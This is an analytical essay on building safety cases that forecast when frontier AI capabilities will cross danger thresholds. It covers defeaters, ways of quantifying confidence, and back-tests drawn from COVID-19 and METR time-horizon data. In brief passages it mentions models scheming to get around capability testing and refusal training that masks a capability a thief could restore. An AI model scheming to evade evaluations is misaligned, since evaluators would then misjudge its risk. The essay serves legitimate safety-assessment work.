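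The template by Goemans and colleagues includes claims similar to claims 1 to 3. It requires a performance threshold, evidence that the test tasks represent the real ability, and elicitation that continues until more effort brings little improvement. It has no equivalent of claim 4, because the developer is making a decision about a model it already has. Goemans and colleagues also treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest probabilities as a subject for further work. A forecaster has to include probabilities, because without one the top claim would present the forecast as certain.

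The safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 concerns an assistant that has the dangerous ability, so the developer cannot argue inability and instead argues that safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit. The case also includes forecasts. In one simulation, a method of evading every safeguard suddenly becomes available, and the risk exceeds the limit three months later, so a developer who can respond within one month would be in time. But this forecast concerns a known model and, unlike a trend line, it simulates a mechanism. The developer can change the numbers for how often people attempt an attack and how long they persist, then run the simulation again.

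Some safety cases come closer to a claim about future models. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) includes the claim that a system will stay incapable even as it learns or its developers modify it during deployment. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fictional robot maker that claims its AI coding agent, including any update over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that time. When an update arrives, the agent may only propose code until the new version passes its tests. The robot maker can therefore examine each version once it arrives, but a forecaster has to make claims about models that don't exist yet.

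Google DeepMind made a "not before D" claim in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where D is the date of the next regular test. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the card assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next test will not reach the capability threshold either. The claim has no probability attached, and the reviewers recommend that developers justify how long a safety case stays valid.

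### "Not before July" and "by July"

In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) start from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety. The company in the example must therefore show that no crossing will come before 1 July, even if its critics have failed to show that one will.

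In arguments about when powerful AI will arrive, sceptics often ask for proof from whoever predicts it by a certain year. An assurance case puts the burden of proof on the other side, and the evidence it needs is different, in places the opposite.

| Input | To claim "not before 1 July" | To claim "by 1 July" |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | An upper limit | A lower limit |
| Doubling time | It will not be shorter than some figure | It will not be longer than some figure |
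| Indicator | No model has the dangerous ability below 64 hours | Every model has it by 64 hours |
| Unreleased models | Evidence about all of them | Evidence about the strongest known one |

Suppose the company's best model has a time horizon between 12 and 24 hours, and the doubling time is between three and six months. With the high starting point and fast growth, the crossing comes in early May 2027. With the low starting point and slow growth, it comes in mid-March 2028. The company can support the claims that the crossing won't come before May 2027 and that it will come by the end of March 2028. For dates in the ten months between, it can't establish whether the crossing will have happened. If the chance of a crossing before July 2027 is 30%, it probably won't happen by then, but the company would still be wrong to claim 90% confidence that it won't.

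Evidence of a slowdown also affects the two claims differently. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original data and finds it plausible that AI capabilities will level off. That is a good reason to doubt the claim that a model will cross by March 2028. It gives much less support to the claim "not before July", because progress could level off after the crossing. METR's November 2026 measurements show no levelling off so far.

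The company also needs its firmest evidence on the upper limit of its model's time horizon, which current tests give much less precisely than the lower limit. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, so a company with that measurement and a 64-hour threshold could not rule out that its model had already reached it.

### Expiry dates and conditions for revision

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the dynamic safety case to make the upkeep of safety cases more active, using an example from aviation. Habli later led the COVID-19 proposal.

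*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) explains how the link to live data could work for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along the taxiway. Engineers attach a measured quantity to a particular claim or assumption, with a limit and a period over which to check it. Suppose a hazardous event happened five times in 1,000 runs, so they estimate its probability at 0.5% and expect it once in the next 200 runs. If it happens once, they keep the estimate. If it happens four times, they raise the estimate to 0.75% (9 in 1,200) and reconsider whether the design is still safe enough.

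An AI company cannot count threshold crossings in this way, because it is trying to prepare for the first one, but it can monitor the case's assumptions. Under claim 4, the highest time horizon consistent with the case is 16 hours in January, 32 hours on 1 April and 64 hours on 1 July. With the expected four-month doubling time, the best model would be at about 27 hours on 1 April. The company should therefore revise the case if a model scores above 32 hours on that date. Measurement error could easily exceed the gap between 27 and 32, so this trigger would sometimes go off by chance and sometimes miss a real acceleration. A lower trigger would catch more accelerations but cause more false alarms.

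Some conditions for revision don't depend on test scores. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters revisit their longer timelines if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, because that would directly threaten the assumption remaining under claim 4. A sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and software tools, plus a set amount of extra training. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case, whatever the date.

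If the safeguard is delayed by a month, the top claim has to hold until 1 August, so the doubling time must be at least 3.5 months instead of three. The forecast becomes harder to defend even though nothing about AI has changed. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls such consequences a "ripple effect" and notes that they are hard to trace through poorly structured documents. If better elicitation raised the January figure from 16 hours to 20, claim 3 would change, the shortest acceptable doubling time under the original deadline would rise to almost 3.6 months, and the acceptable growth in every later test would fall.

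*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting safety claims to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. This would suit claims 3 and 4, where new scores arrive regularly. Software could recalculate the doubling time overnight, but someone would still have to judge whether scores on the hacking challenges reliably indicate how well an AI system could attack real networks.

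The whole case expires on 1 July at the latest. If the safeguard is ready by then, the company needs a different case about whether the safeguard works, much like the one by Clymer and colleagues. The test results go out of date sooner, so the company might set a deadline of 1 April for testing again and renewing the claims. It should also decide in January what will happen if that deadline is missed. Since the burden of proof is on the company, it has no grounds to assume that its models are still below the threshold once the case expires. The consistent default would be to pause training until someone renews the case.

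## Recording doubts and judging confidence

Each claim in the worked example comes with a note of what would overturn it. A critic who suspects that a claim has already been overturned needs a place to record that doubt, and the company needs to know how far it can rely on the forecast until someone resolves it. The 2020 proposal for COVID-19 models covered neither need. By then, safety engineers had borrowed from philosophy a way to record doubts, but they still disagree about how to turn doubts into a level of confidence.

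### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the conclusion without giving any reason to deny it. In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. Its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, but it may still be red, because red objects also look red in red light.

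Goodenough and colleagues add undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence. They illustrate all three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies, the evidence is true but no longer establishes that Tweety can fly, which undercuts the argument. If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is false, which undermines the argument. The conclusion can still be true in that case, because bats can fly.

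Claim 3 of the worked example is that none of the company's current models has a time horizon above 16 hours. A critic could attack it in any of these ways.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example against claim 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An outside team gets a time horizon of 24 hours from the same model |
| Undermining | The evidence | The elicitation report describes an earlier version of the model |
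| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tests followed the procedure, but attackers have software tools that the testers lacked |

The company would correct its figure to answer the outside team, and repeat the tests to answer the complaint about the earlier version. To answer the complaint about tools, it would need a different test or a weaker claim. The critic who makes that complaint does not need to offer a rival forecast, because missing tools are a good reason to doubt the 16-hour figure even if nobody knows the right one.

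### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues build confidence only by removing doubts, a method they trace to Francis Bacon. A successful test adds no confidence until somebody says which doubt it removes. They write confidence as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number removed. In one example, the claim that a device's keypad markings are unambiguous has a confidence of 4 out of 6. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the device were not typical and that the conditions were not typical. The 4 out of 6 is not a fraction, and it does not mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

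A company could inflate the count from 4 out of 6 to 14 out of 16 by thinking up ten trivial doubts and removing them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the rationale for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. The rationale matters most when an author dismisses a doubt, because it lets a reviewer check the reasoning. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the doubts that remain than in the total.

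They also hold that confidence rises with each doubt removed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether removing a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. For a forecast, the answer probably depends on whether the forecasters had already considered the doubt when they set the original number. If the company's 90% already included some chance of poor elicitation, ruling that out should raise the number. If nobody had thought of poor elicitation, the 90% was too high, and ruling out poor elicitation only makes the original number reasonable.

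Anyone can raise doubts indefinitely, so Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim is obvious enough that no further doubt about it is credible. That works for a keypad review that followed accepted practice. Very little about models that nobody has trained is that obvious, so a forecaster will usually have to stop with some doubts unresolved.

### What happens after somebody raises a doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, has explicit rules for such doubts. Under the rules in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a critic can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The claim it points to immediately counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. Somebody then has to sharpen the doubt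 into a specific counterclaim and investigate it.

| Outcome | What the investigation finds | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The doubt is mistaken | The claim stands, and the doubt stays on file as a comment |
| Sustained | The doubt is justified | The claim is unsupported until the authors change the case, and perhaps the system |
| Accepted as a residual risk | The doubt remains, but its likelihood and impact are small | The claim stands, with the reasons for accepting the risk |
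| Unresolved | Nothing conclusive, or nobody has looked | The claim and everything above it stay unsupported |

In one of their examples, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A critic objects that any of them might fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no evidence about how long the switch or the wiring will last, so the doubt remains unresolved. The remedy is to rewrite the claim to specify how long the light should last, and then find evidence for that. Claim 3 has the same weakness, since it relies on January tests but has to hold until July.

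These rules favour the critic, because one vague remark is enough to leave the top claim unsupported. A hostile reviewer could delay a good case by making dozens of such remarks. A company in a hurry will be tempted to call every doubt a residual risk. The rules are still worth keeping, but someone other than the case's author should decide which risks are small enough to accept.

Assurance 2.0 also sets a standard that a forecast cannot fully meet. Confidence in the top claim should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. News of a faster training method would change anyone's judgement of claim 4, that the trend will not speed up too much before 1 July. The company can only accept the possibility of such news as a residual risk or allow for it in the probability attached to the top claim.

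### A doubt about elicitation

Suppose that on 1 January a reviewer writes against claim 3: "Unless a better set-up would get more than 16 hours from these models." With the expected doubling time of four months, models would cross the threshold on 1 September, two months after the safeguard is ready on 1 July. The table shows how that two-month margin changes if the tests understated what the models can do.

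| Time horizon with better elicitation | Expected crossing | Shortest doubling time that still rules out a crossing before 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (the tests were right) | 1 September | 3 months |
| 20 hours | About 22 July | 3.6 months |
| 24 hours | About 20 June | 4.2 months |
| 32 hours | 1 May | 6 months |

If the true figure is 41% above the measured one, the two-month margin is gone. A smaller gap can already put the claim "not before 1 July" in doubt, because as the gap grows, the doubling times that the company has to rule out quickly approach the four months it expects.

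A shortfall of that size is plausible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a checklist of defeaters for cyber safety cases, one of which prompts developers to lower their confidence if comparable test methods have missed a capability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks they could do at a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The novices with models often scored close to the models working alone, and sometimes beat them. Testing a model by itself can therefore understate what even people with little expertise could do with it. These results can't be converted into hours on hacking challenges, so the company would have to measure its own shortfall.

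The obvious way to do that is to let outsiders look for a better set-up, but a failed search may be weak evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend judging evidence by how much likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that the January tests reached full strength, and the outsiders have two weeks to search. If the claim is true, they will find nothing 95% of the time. If a better set-up exists, they may still miss it 60% of the time. Finding nothing is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a reader who was 50% confident in the claim should move to 61%. With more time and permission to retrain the model, the outsiders might miss a better set-up only 10% of the time, and finding nothing would then move the reader from 50% to 90%.

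If the outsiders find nothing in the longer search, the company can mark the doubt as refuted and record what they tried. If they get 17 hours, the company can correct the figure and accept the risk that another team would get slightly more, provided its evidence on the trend comfortably rules out doubling times of 3.1 months or less. If they get 24 hours, they have rebutted claim 3, and the company would have to do more than edit the document. It would have to build the safeguard faster, slow its training or put temporary protections in place by June.

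If the company never investigates this doubt, it cannot support the claim that the safeguard will be ready in time. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. This one ranks near the top because it is plausible, could move the crossing by months and needs only a few weeks of testing.

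A test run in January cannot settle whether somebody will find a better set-up in May. Barrett and colleagues propose a separate category, contextual doubt, for outside factors such as this that a developer cannot control. The developer can watch for new methods and leave a margin for them, but the doubt will remain for as long as the forecast runs.

### A doubt about whether the indicator tracks harm

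A model may also do well on tests but be of little use to an attacker. The company can test its models' hacking on a replica network, but practical help in biology is harder to test. Suppose a second threshold concerns models that greatly improve a novice's chance of doing the laboratory work needed to make a virus, and the indicator is a score on written virology questions. A critic could accept every score and still doubt that the scores show practical help, and that doubt would be an undercutting defeater.

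Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the link directly. Between June and August 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

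The main measure, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The largest gap on an individual task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

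So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project, because the laboratory was already equipped and nobody had to obtain materials or join the steps together. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better tools may help more.

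The study offers two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Second, participants may not have got as much from the models as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

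The trial weakens some forecasts more than others. It is a serious problem for any forecast that models will give novices substantial practical help by a certain date because benchmark scores will be high by then. Models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks in 2025, yet nearly everyone in the trial failed. The forecast is unsupported until someone shows what benchmark score corresponds to substantial practical help.

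The trial gives much less support to a company's claim that no model will cross its threshold before a certain date. If the threshold is a doubling of novices' success, the trial cannot show even that the mid-2025 models were below it, because the pooled interval includes a doubling. Those models are also too old for a forecast made now. The results came out six months after the last session, so a company that repeated the trial for each new model would always be behind. It could run shorter trials of single steps, where a difference is easier to detect, but it would then have to argue from those results to a conclusion about the whole task.

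### What a failed assumption means

Without the link between benchmark scores and real help, a forecast is unsupported but not disproved. Models might still give novices substantial help by the forecast date, for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Bloomfield and colleagues build this distinction into their rules. An argument has the form "if these claims are all true, the conclusion is true". Inferring that the conclusion is false because one of the claims is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, "if it rained, the street is wet" does not imply that the street is dry whenever it hasn't rained, because somebody may have washed it.

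If the doubling time in the worked example falls to two and a half months, claim 4 is false and the time horizon could reach 64 hours in early June. The top claim might still be true, because a model with a 64-hour time horizon may not yet be able to take over the company's replica network. The failure of claim 4 therefore defeats the company's argument that there will be no crossing before July, but doesn't show that there will be one.

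The difference may not matter for the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a verdict of "unsupported" has the same practical effect as a verdict of "false" when the claim is that the argument establishes safety. A company with the burden of proof is in that position, so it should act as if the safeguard might be late, without announcing that it expects a crossing.

### Five assumptions at 90%

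Suppose reviewers judge each of the five claims in the worked example 90% likely to be true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all five are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false does not change how likely the others are.

In 100 forecasts like this one, each of the five claims would be false ten times. If no two were ever false in the same forecast, all five would hold in 50 forecasts. If they were always false together, all five would hold in 90. The probability that all five hold can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and the five separate probabilities are not enough to narrow that range.

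Some of the claims would probably fail together. A new training method could make claim 4 fail by speeding up the trend, and claim 2 fail by producing models that are unusually good at attacking networks for their time horizon. If claim 2 fails in 60% of the cases where claim 4 does, both hold with probability 0.86, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. Others may tend to fail separately. A company with one small testing team might do thorough elicitation and neglect its register of unreleased models, or the reverse. In the biology trial, a single fact, that participants got too little out of the models, bears on both elicitation and the link between scores and harm.

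A correct joint probability is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the forecast is right, because the forecast can be right even when a claim fails. If all five claims hold with probability 0.59, and the top claim is true in half of the cases where at least one fails, the top claim has a probability of about 0.8. Without information about those cases, the company knows only that the probability is at least 0.59, or at least 0.5 if it cannot assume that the five claims are independent.

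### Numerical schemes and their critics

Engineers have tried to improve on multiplication. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), found twelve proposed schemes. Five use Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst gives probabilities for the basic evidence and describes how each claim depends on the ones beneath it, and software calculates the rest. Habli helped to write one of these five several years before the COVID-19 proposal. In that scheme, confidence in a claim is a weighted average of confidence in whatever supports it.

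Another six schemes draw on Dempster–Shafer theory and related theories, which separate disbelief from ignorance. In a common version, belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. A claim that nobody has investigated can have an uncertainty of 1, while a claim with equally good evidence on both sides might have 0.45 for belief, 0.45 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty. A single probability of 50% would not distinguish the two claims. The last scheme uses only weighted averages.

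Graydon and Holloway reran the published examples where they could, then looked for similar arguments that would produce an implausible answer. They found at least one for nine of the twelve schemes. Only two schemes came with any empirical assessment. The others mostly rested on a worked example with a believable result, which cannot show that a scheme is reliable in general. In the forecast, if four claims are certain and the fifth has no support at all, an equal-weight average still gives 80% confidence in an argument that needs all five. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such schemes need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

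Earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 offered two ways to calculate confidence: multiplying the probabilities of the claims or adding up the doubts about them. Adding five doubts of 10%, for example, gives a lower limit of 0.5 on confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025), because the result falls with every layer of argument and hardly reflects how the argument works. A conclusion may need all of its supporting claims, or each claim may be a separate reason to believe it. If either of two independent lines of evidence would be enough alone, and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%, whereas multiplying would give 64%.

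Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of support, and they show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is progress, but it falls short of the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. A forecaster would also have to be careful about calling the time horizon and the capability index "independent", since both use the same conversion to hours.

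The argument for using numbers is that words are vague. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that, before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. But they also describe the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' worries about how seals would behave in the cold. In their method, reviewers first check the logic and try to defeat the argument. Only then do they use numbers to see where confidence is lowest or how much confidence they would lose by using a cheaper test.

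### Numbers in a safety case for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues tried the older calculations on one small part of an AI safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. This part was the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Seven judgements supported the claim, and each was given an illustrative probability, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main pieces of evidence. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts gave zero confidence. To reach 95%, each judgement would need to be about 99.3% certain, and a complete case has many more parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anybody could justify such figures, particularly for judgements about the future.

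They also tried to make the probabilities less subjective. Fifty copies of a language model, GPT-4o mini, estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the template was to be right. Each copy was then given a summary of the others' answers and revised its own. Seven of the doubts came out between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that overall scores miss real capabilities. The eighth, that models would scheme to get around the testing, came out at 19%. Repeating the process ten times gave similar results.

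Similar answers from copies of one model show that the process is repeatable, but the copies could all share the same mistake. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how well it judges doubts of this kind. Treating the eight estimates as independent would give a chance of about 1 in 3,700 that none of the doubts is right. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove or reduce most of the doubts with more work, so this figure would be useless for judging the template. The estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to produce numbers improved the case even where the numbers were hard to defend.

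A forecast needs at least one probability, because the company has to weigh the chance of a crossing against the drawbacks of acting early. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a probability inside the claim, which the argument must justify, from one that reviewers attach to the argument afterwards. The 90% in the worked example is inside the claim, so the company must support it with evidence, such as the spread of past doubling times and an allowance for poor elicitation. Reviewers can better express their confidence in the argument as a short list of open doubts, each with its effect on the crossing date. For an executive deciding when to start the safeguard, "if attackers can get 24 hours from this model, the crossing comes about ten weeks earlier" is more useful than an overall confidence of 0.59.

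## Testing a forecast before its outcome is known

Reviewers can list every open doubt about a forecast without learning how often forecasts of that kind come true. For that, they need to compare forecasts with outcomes, and an outcome can be missing for three reasons. It may be late, because it comes after the decision the forecast informs. It may be altered, because the decision changes what happens and nobody sees the situation the forecaster described. Or it may be undefined, because nobody has agreed what would count as the outcome.

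Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths a few weeks ahead could be checked a month later. That was too late for an official ordering supplies, but the result could be used to judge the next forecast. Report 9 predicted 510,000 deaths if nobody acted, and no later count could show whether that figure was right because the government and the public did act. Even a death toll needs a definition, since US states revised their counts, sometimes reported a backlog in a single week, and had different totals in different databases.

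### Forecasts that people could score within weeks

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected and stored forecasts from many research groups. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They compared 28 models over 79 weeks in 55 locations, mostly on forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

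Each forecast consisted of intervals, such as a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. The score combines a penalty for each interval. For a single 95% interval, the penalty is:

penalty = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

The penalty for a 95% range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The 40 comes from dividing 2 by the 5% chance of a miss, and a lower penalty is better. Suppose 210 people die. A range of 100 to 200 gets 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, while a range of 80 to 260 gets 180. False confidence adds heavily to the penalty, but so does width, so nobody can do well by always giving an enormous range.

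Of the 28 models, 18 beat a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. The best was the ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible models. It had 39% less error than the naive forecast, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Three models had 95% intervals that contained the outcome only about a third of the time. A few months of scores would reveal such overconfidence more reliably than a review of the models' documents.

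Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week. The forecasts also did badly when officials most needed them, tending to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

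### Projections that depended on a scenario

For longer-range planning, a second group of modellers projected what would happen if certain conditions held, instead of predicting what would happen. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, assessed 14 public rounds of these projections, which looked 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain conditions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

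A projection of this kind can be wrong because its scenario never happened or because the model misjudged what would happen under that scenario. To separate these causes, Howerton and colleagues kept only the 31% of projected weeks in which a scenario was close to real events. Most of the other weeks assumed conditions too far from what happened to test the models fairly. Scenarios about measures such as social distancing, the subject of Report 9, could not be checked for lack of data.

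The two evaluations used different designs, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| | Forecast Hub | Scenario Modeling Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will happen? | What would happen if these conditions held? |
| Distance | Mostly 1 to 4 weeks | 12 to 52 weeks |
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% intervals | 90% | 78–80% |
| Error in deaths compared with a naive forecast | 39% lower | 58% lower |
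| Main reason for a missing outcome | Late, by a few weeks | Altered, or the scenario did not happen |

The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before a variant that none of them had included became dominant. Each round took an average of five weeks to prepare, and the arrival of Omicron made one round obsolete before its release. The combined projection was right 43% of the time about whether cases, hospital admissions and deaths were rising, flat or falling, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it correctly identified only 24% of the increases.

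A reviewer of an assurance case cannot infer from accurate assumptions that a forecast will be accurate, or the reverse. Most later estimates of how easily the Delta variant of COVID-19 spread fell within the range modellers had assumed, yet their projections for the Delta wave were the worst of any period, probably because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. In 43% of comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not give the best projections, which suggests to Howerton and colleagues that the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

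### Which outcomes are missing for AI

The crossing of a capability threshold comes too late to test a company's forecast before it acts, because the company makes the forecast in order to act first. Pausing training changes the crossing date, but building a safeguard does not stop models from improving, so the crossing still happens and the company can compare its date with the forecast. A safeguard that works does change how much harm occurs, so the company may never learn whether it sensibly estimated the harm from being unprepared. Crossing dates are therefore easier to test than Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths, but estimates of harm are no easier.

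Acting on a warning can also make the indicator less reliable. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews early warnings of climate tipping points, where a gradual change such as warming sets off an abrupt one. It notes that some measures to stabilise a system could make the usual warning signs misleading. An AI company could cause a similar problem by training its models to refuse hacking challenges. The models' scores would fall, but someone who stole a model and removed the refusals might find it as capable as before.

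Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that nobody can measure a prediction's skill unless it has a time limit. The prediction "AI will eventually be able to take over company networks" can never turn out wrong, but it could if "eventually" were replaced with "before 1 July 2027", provided that people agree on what a takeover is. Vague definitions can affect a forecast more than evidence does. In the large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Two people who accept both dates could give forecasts for "human-level AI" that are 69 years apart if they use the term for different milestones.

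If the outcome of a forecast is undefined, the forecaster can define it on the first day by writing down the test procedure. If later decisions could alter the outcome, the forecast needs a stated condition, such as "if we keep to our training plan", and should be scored only if that condition holds. Outcomes that arrive late are harder to deal with. Forecasters have four partial substitutes for them: back-tests on past data, scores on intermediate points, agreement between forecasting methods, and rules for revision set in advance.

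### A back-test from March 2025 to March 2026

In a back-test, a forecaster applies a method to old data and compares the result with what happened next. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, and a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the best time horizon should have doubled 1.71 times by March 2026, a 3.3-fold increase.

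METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so comparing the old starting point with a new result would measure both progress and the change of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% interval from 32 to 106 minutes. A 3.3-fold increase would bring that to 3 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the best model on 20 March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the same suite.

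| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for March 2026 | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (new suite) | 7 months | 3 h 17 min | 3.7 |
| 106 minutes (top of the interval) | 7 months | 5 h 48 min | 2.1 |
| 60 minutes | 4 months | 8 h | 1.5 |
| 50 minutes (old suite, for comparison) | 7 months | 2 h 44 min | 4.4 |

The first row is the proper test, and the forecast failed it badly. On that trend, a company with a threshold at 12 hours would have expected a model to reach it in April 2027. If the safeguard needed six months of lead time, the company would have started work on it in October 2026, seven months after a model had reached the threshold.

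Measurement error could explain part of the miss. The interval for Opus 4.6 goes down to 5.3 hours, which is below the forecast in the second row. But that comparison holds only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true figure is near the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's is near the bottom. METR tested both models on the same suite, so an error in the task lengths would tend to move both figures in the same direction. METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about optimising AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The reduced figure is still more than twice the forecast.

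The third row uses a rate that was already under discussion. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have dropped to four months in 2024. That rate gives 8 hours, well inside Opus 4.6's interval. The result is therefore consistent with exponential growth, but not at the seven-month rate.

Anyone running the test today knows the outcome, so the result doesn't show that the forecaster should have chosen four months. In March 2025, the faster rate rested on about a year of data. A back-test can rule out a method that would have failed, but it is poor evidence for one that somebody picked because it fits. Few separate tests are possible, because the record since 2019 contains only about seven non-overlapping years, and a single change in how companies train models could have affected the last two or three.

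### The record of forecasts made in advance

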